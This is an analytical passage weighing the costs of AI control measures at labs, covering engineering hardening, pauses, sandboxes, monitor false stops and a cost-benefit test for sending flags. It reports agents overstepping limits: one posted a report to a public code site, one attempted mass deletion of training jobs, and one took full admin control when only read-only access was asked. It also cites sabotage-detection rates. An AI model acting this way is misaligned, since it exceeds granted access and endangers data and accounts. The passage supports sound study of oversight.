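The largest disruptions to other work that Anthropic has disclosed came from preparing its systems. In a hardening effort that began in April, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left pretraining or RL to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

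Anthropic doesn't say how long each person was away. If the 150 engineers spent two to three months on this work, the total was about 25 to 38 person-years, not counting the researchers or the delayed products. That is about two hours of human work for each of the 30,000 agents Anthropic was running in August, roughly the time a single audit of the fine-tuning task takes.

Not all of this work should be attributed to controlling agents, because it also protects Anthropic against thieves and other outside attackers, and some of it went into reliability improvements the company would have needed anyway. But affordance limits depend on this kind of engineering. Sandboxes also need upkeep, so a smaller amount of work continues after the engineers return to their old jobs.

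Pauses can set back a lot of work because they affect everyone at once. Suppose that agents have made a laboratory twice as productive and that it stops using them for two weeks, as OpenAI nearly did in September. If its staff work at their old pace, it loses about a week of progress. That is 2% of a year's work, about as much as it would lose to a monitor that slowed the whole laboratory by 2% all year. The loss is larger if expensive computing clusters stand idle or if people have forgotten how to do the agents' work.

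A laboratory may also have to pause after an incident because it spent too little on control earlier. If a better-configured sandbox would have prevented the incident, the avoided pause counts as a benefit of the sandbox. Comparing protocols only by their daily costs therefore makes cheap ones look better than they are.

### The harm avoided

Anthropic has described three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company:

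- After an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- An agent attempted the mass deletion of training jobs described earlier.
- An agent that had been asked to set up read-only access to billing information chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

In each case, the agent then found a safer route or asked the user. All three are overreach that a laboratory would want to stop even if it were sure that its models had no hidden aims, and none looks like sabotage. Monitoring may therefore be worthwhile even without counting the protection it offers against a misaligned model.

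The second case is the easiest to price. Suppose the deletions would have destroyed 12 hours of work on each of 300 processors, or 3,600 processor-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $7,200. Eight false stops in each of 1,000 two-day tasks would add up to 8,000. If each wasted one minute of an agent's time, the total would be 133 agent-hours, or about $1,000 at the agents' hourly model spending in the shadow evaluations. Preventing one such incident would easily cover that cost. But if each false stop also took a minute of an engineer's time, at $100 an hour, the cost would rise by more than $13,000, and the monitor would need to prevent about two such incidents to break even.

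The damage from a leaked report or an account takeover is harder to price because it depends on who discovers the exposure. Anthropic also chose these examples, and another safeguard might have stopped some of the actions. It doesn't give the period in which the actions occurred, how many similar ones got through, or how many harmless ones the classifier blocked in that time.

For a single flag, Trębacz and colleagues propose a simple test. A warning is worth sending to a person if

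P(correct) × harm avoided > cost of checking + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that checking a flag takes 15 minutes and a false alarm delays the work by an hour. In the earlier example of routine coding, 48% of flagged tasks were sabotaged, so a flag is worthwhile if catching the sabotage saves more than about 1.6 hours. In open-ended research, only 3% of flagged tasks were sabotaged, so catching the sabotage has to save more than about 41 hours. Catching serious sabotage would easily save more than that, but catching a small mistake in one recipe might not.

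The test does not account for people losing patience. Trębacz and colleagues chose to let their code reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for more reliable warnings, because people bypass a system that is slow or noisy. A flag that is worth sending on its own can therefore still do harm if it is the twentieth that morning and leads the engineer to turn the monitor off.

### Costs that laboratories don't publish

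OpenAI says it tracks how much delay its automatic reviewer adds, but it hasn't published the figure. Nor does any laboratory appear to have published:

- the share of its computing that goes to monitoring or resampling
- the false-stop rate of a monitor that judges whole trajectories
- the hours that staff spend answering agents' requests, investigating flags and auditing finished work
- the projects that agents abandon, or never start, because they lack access
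- the research lost during a pause
- the usefulness of its agents under a full protocol

The last of these would matter most, and a laboratory could measure it for ordinary work. It could randomly assign similar tasks to its normal protocol or a lighter one, keep both groups in isolated environments, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing which group they came from. It would have to count the engineers' time as well as the agents', since an agent can look more productive because people are doing more work to support it. The laboratory couldn't safely run this experiment on its most sensitive clusters, where the protocols are likely to be strictest and to reduce useful work the most.
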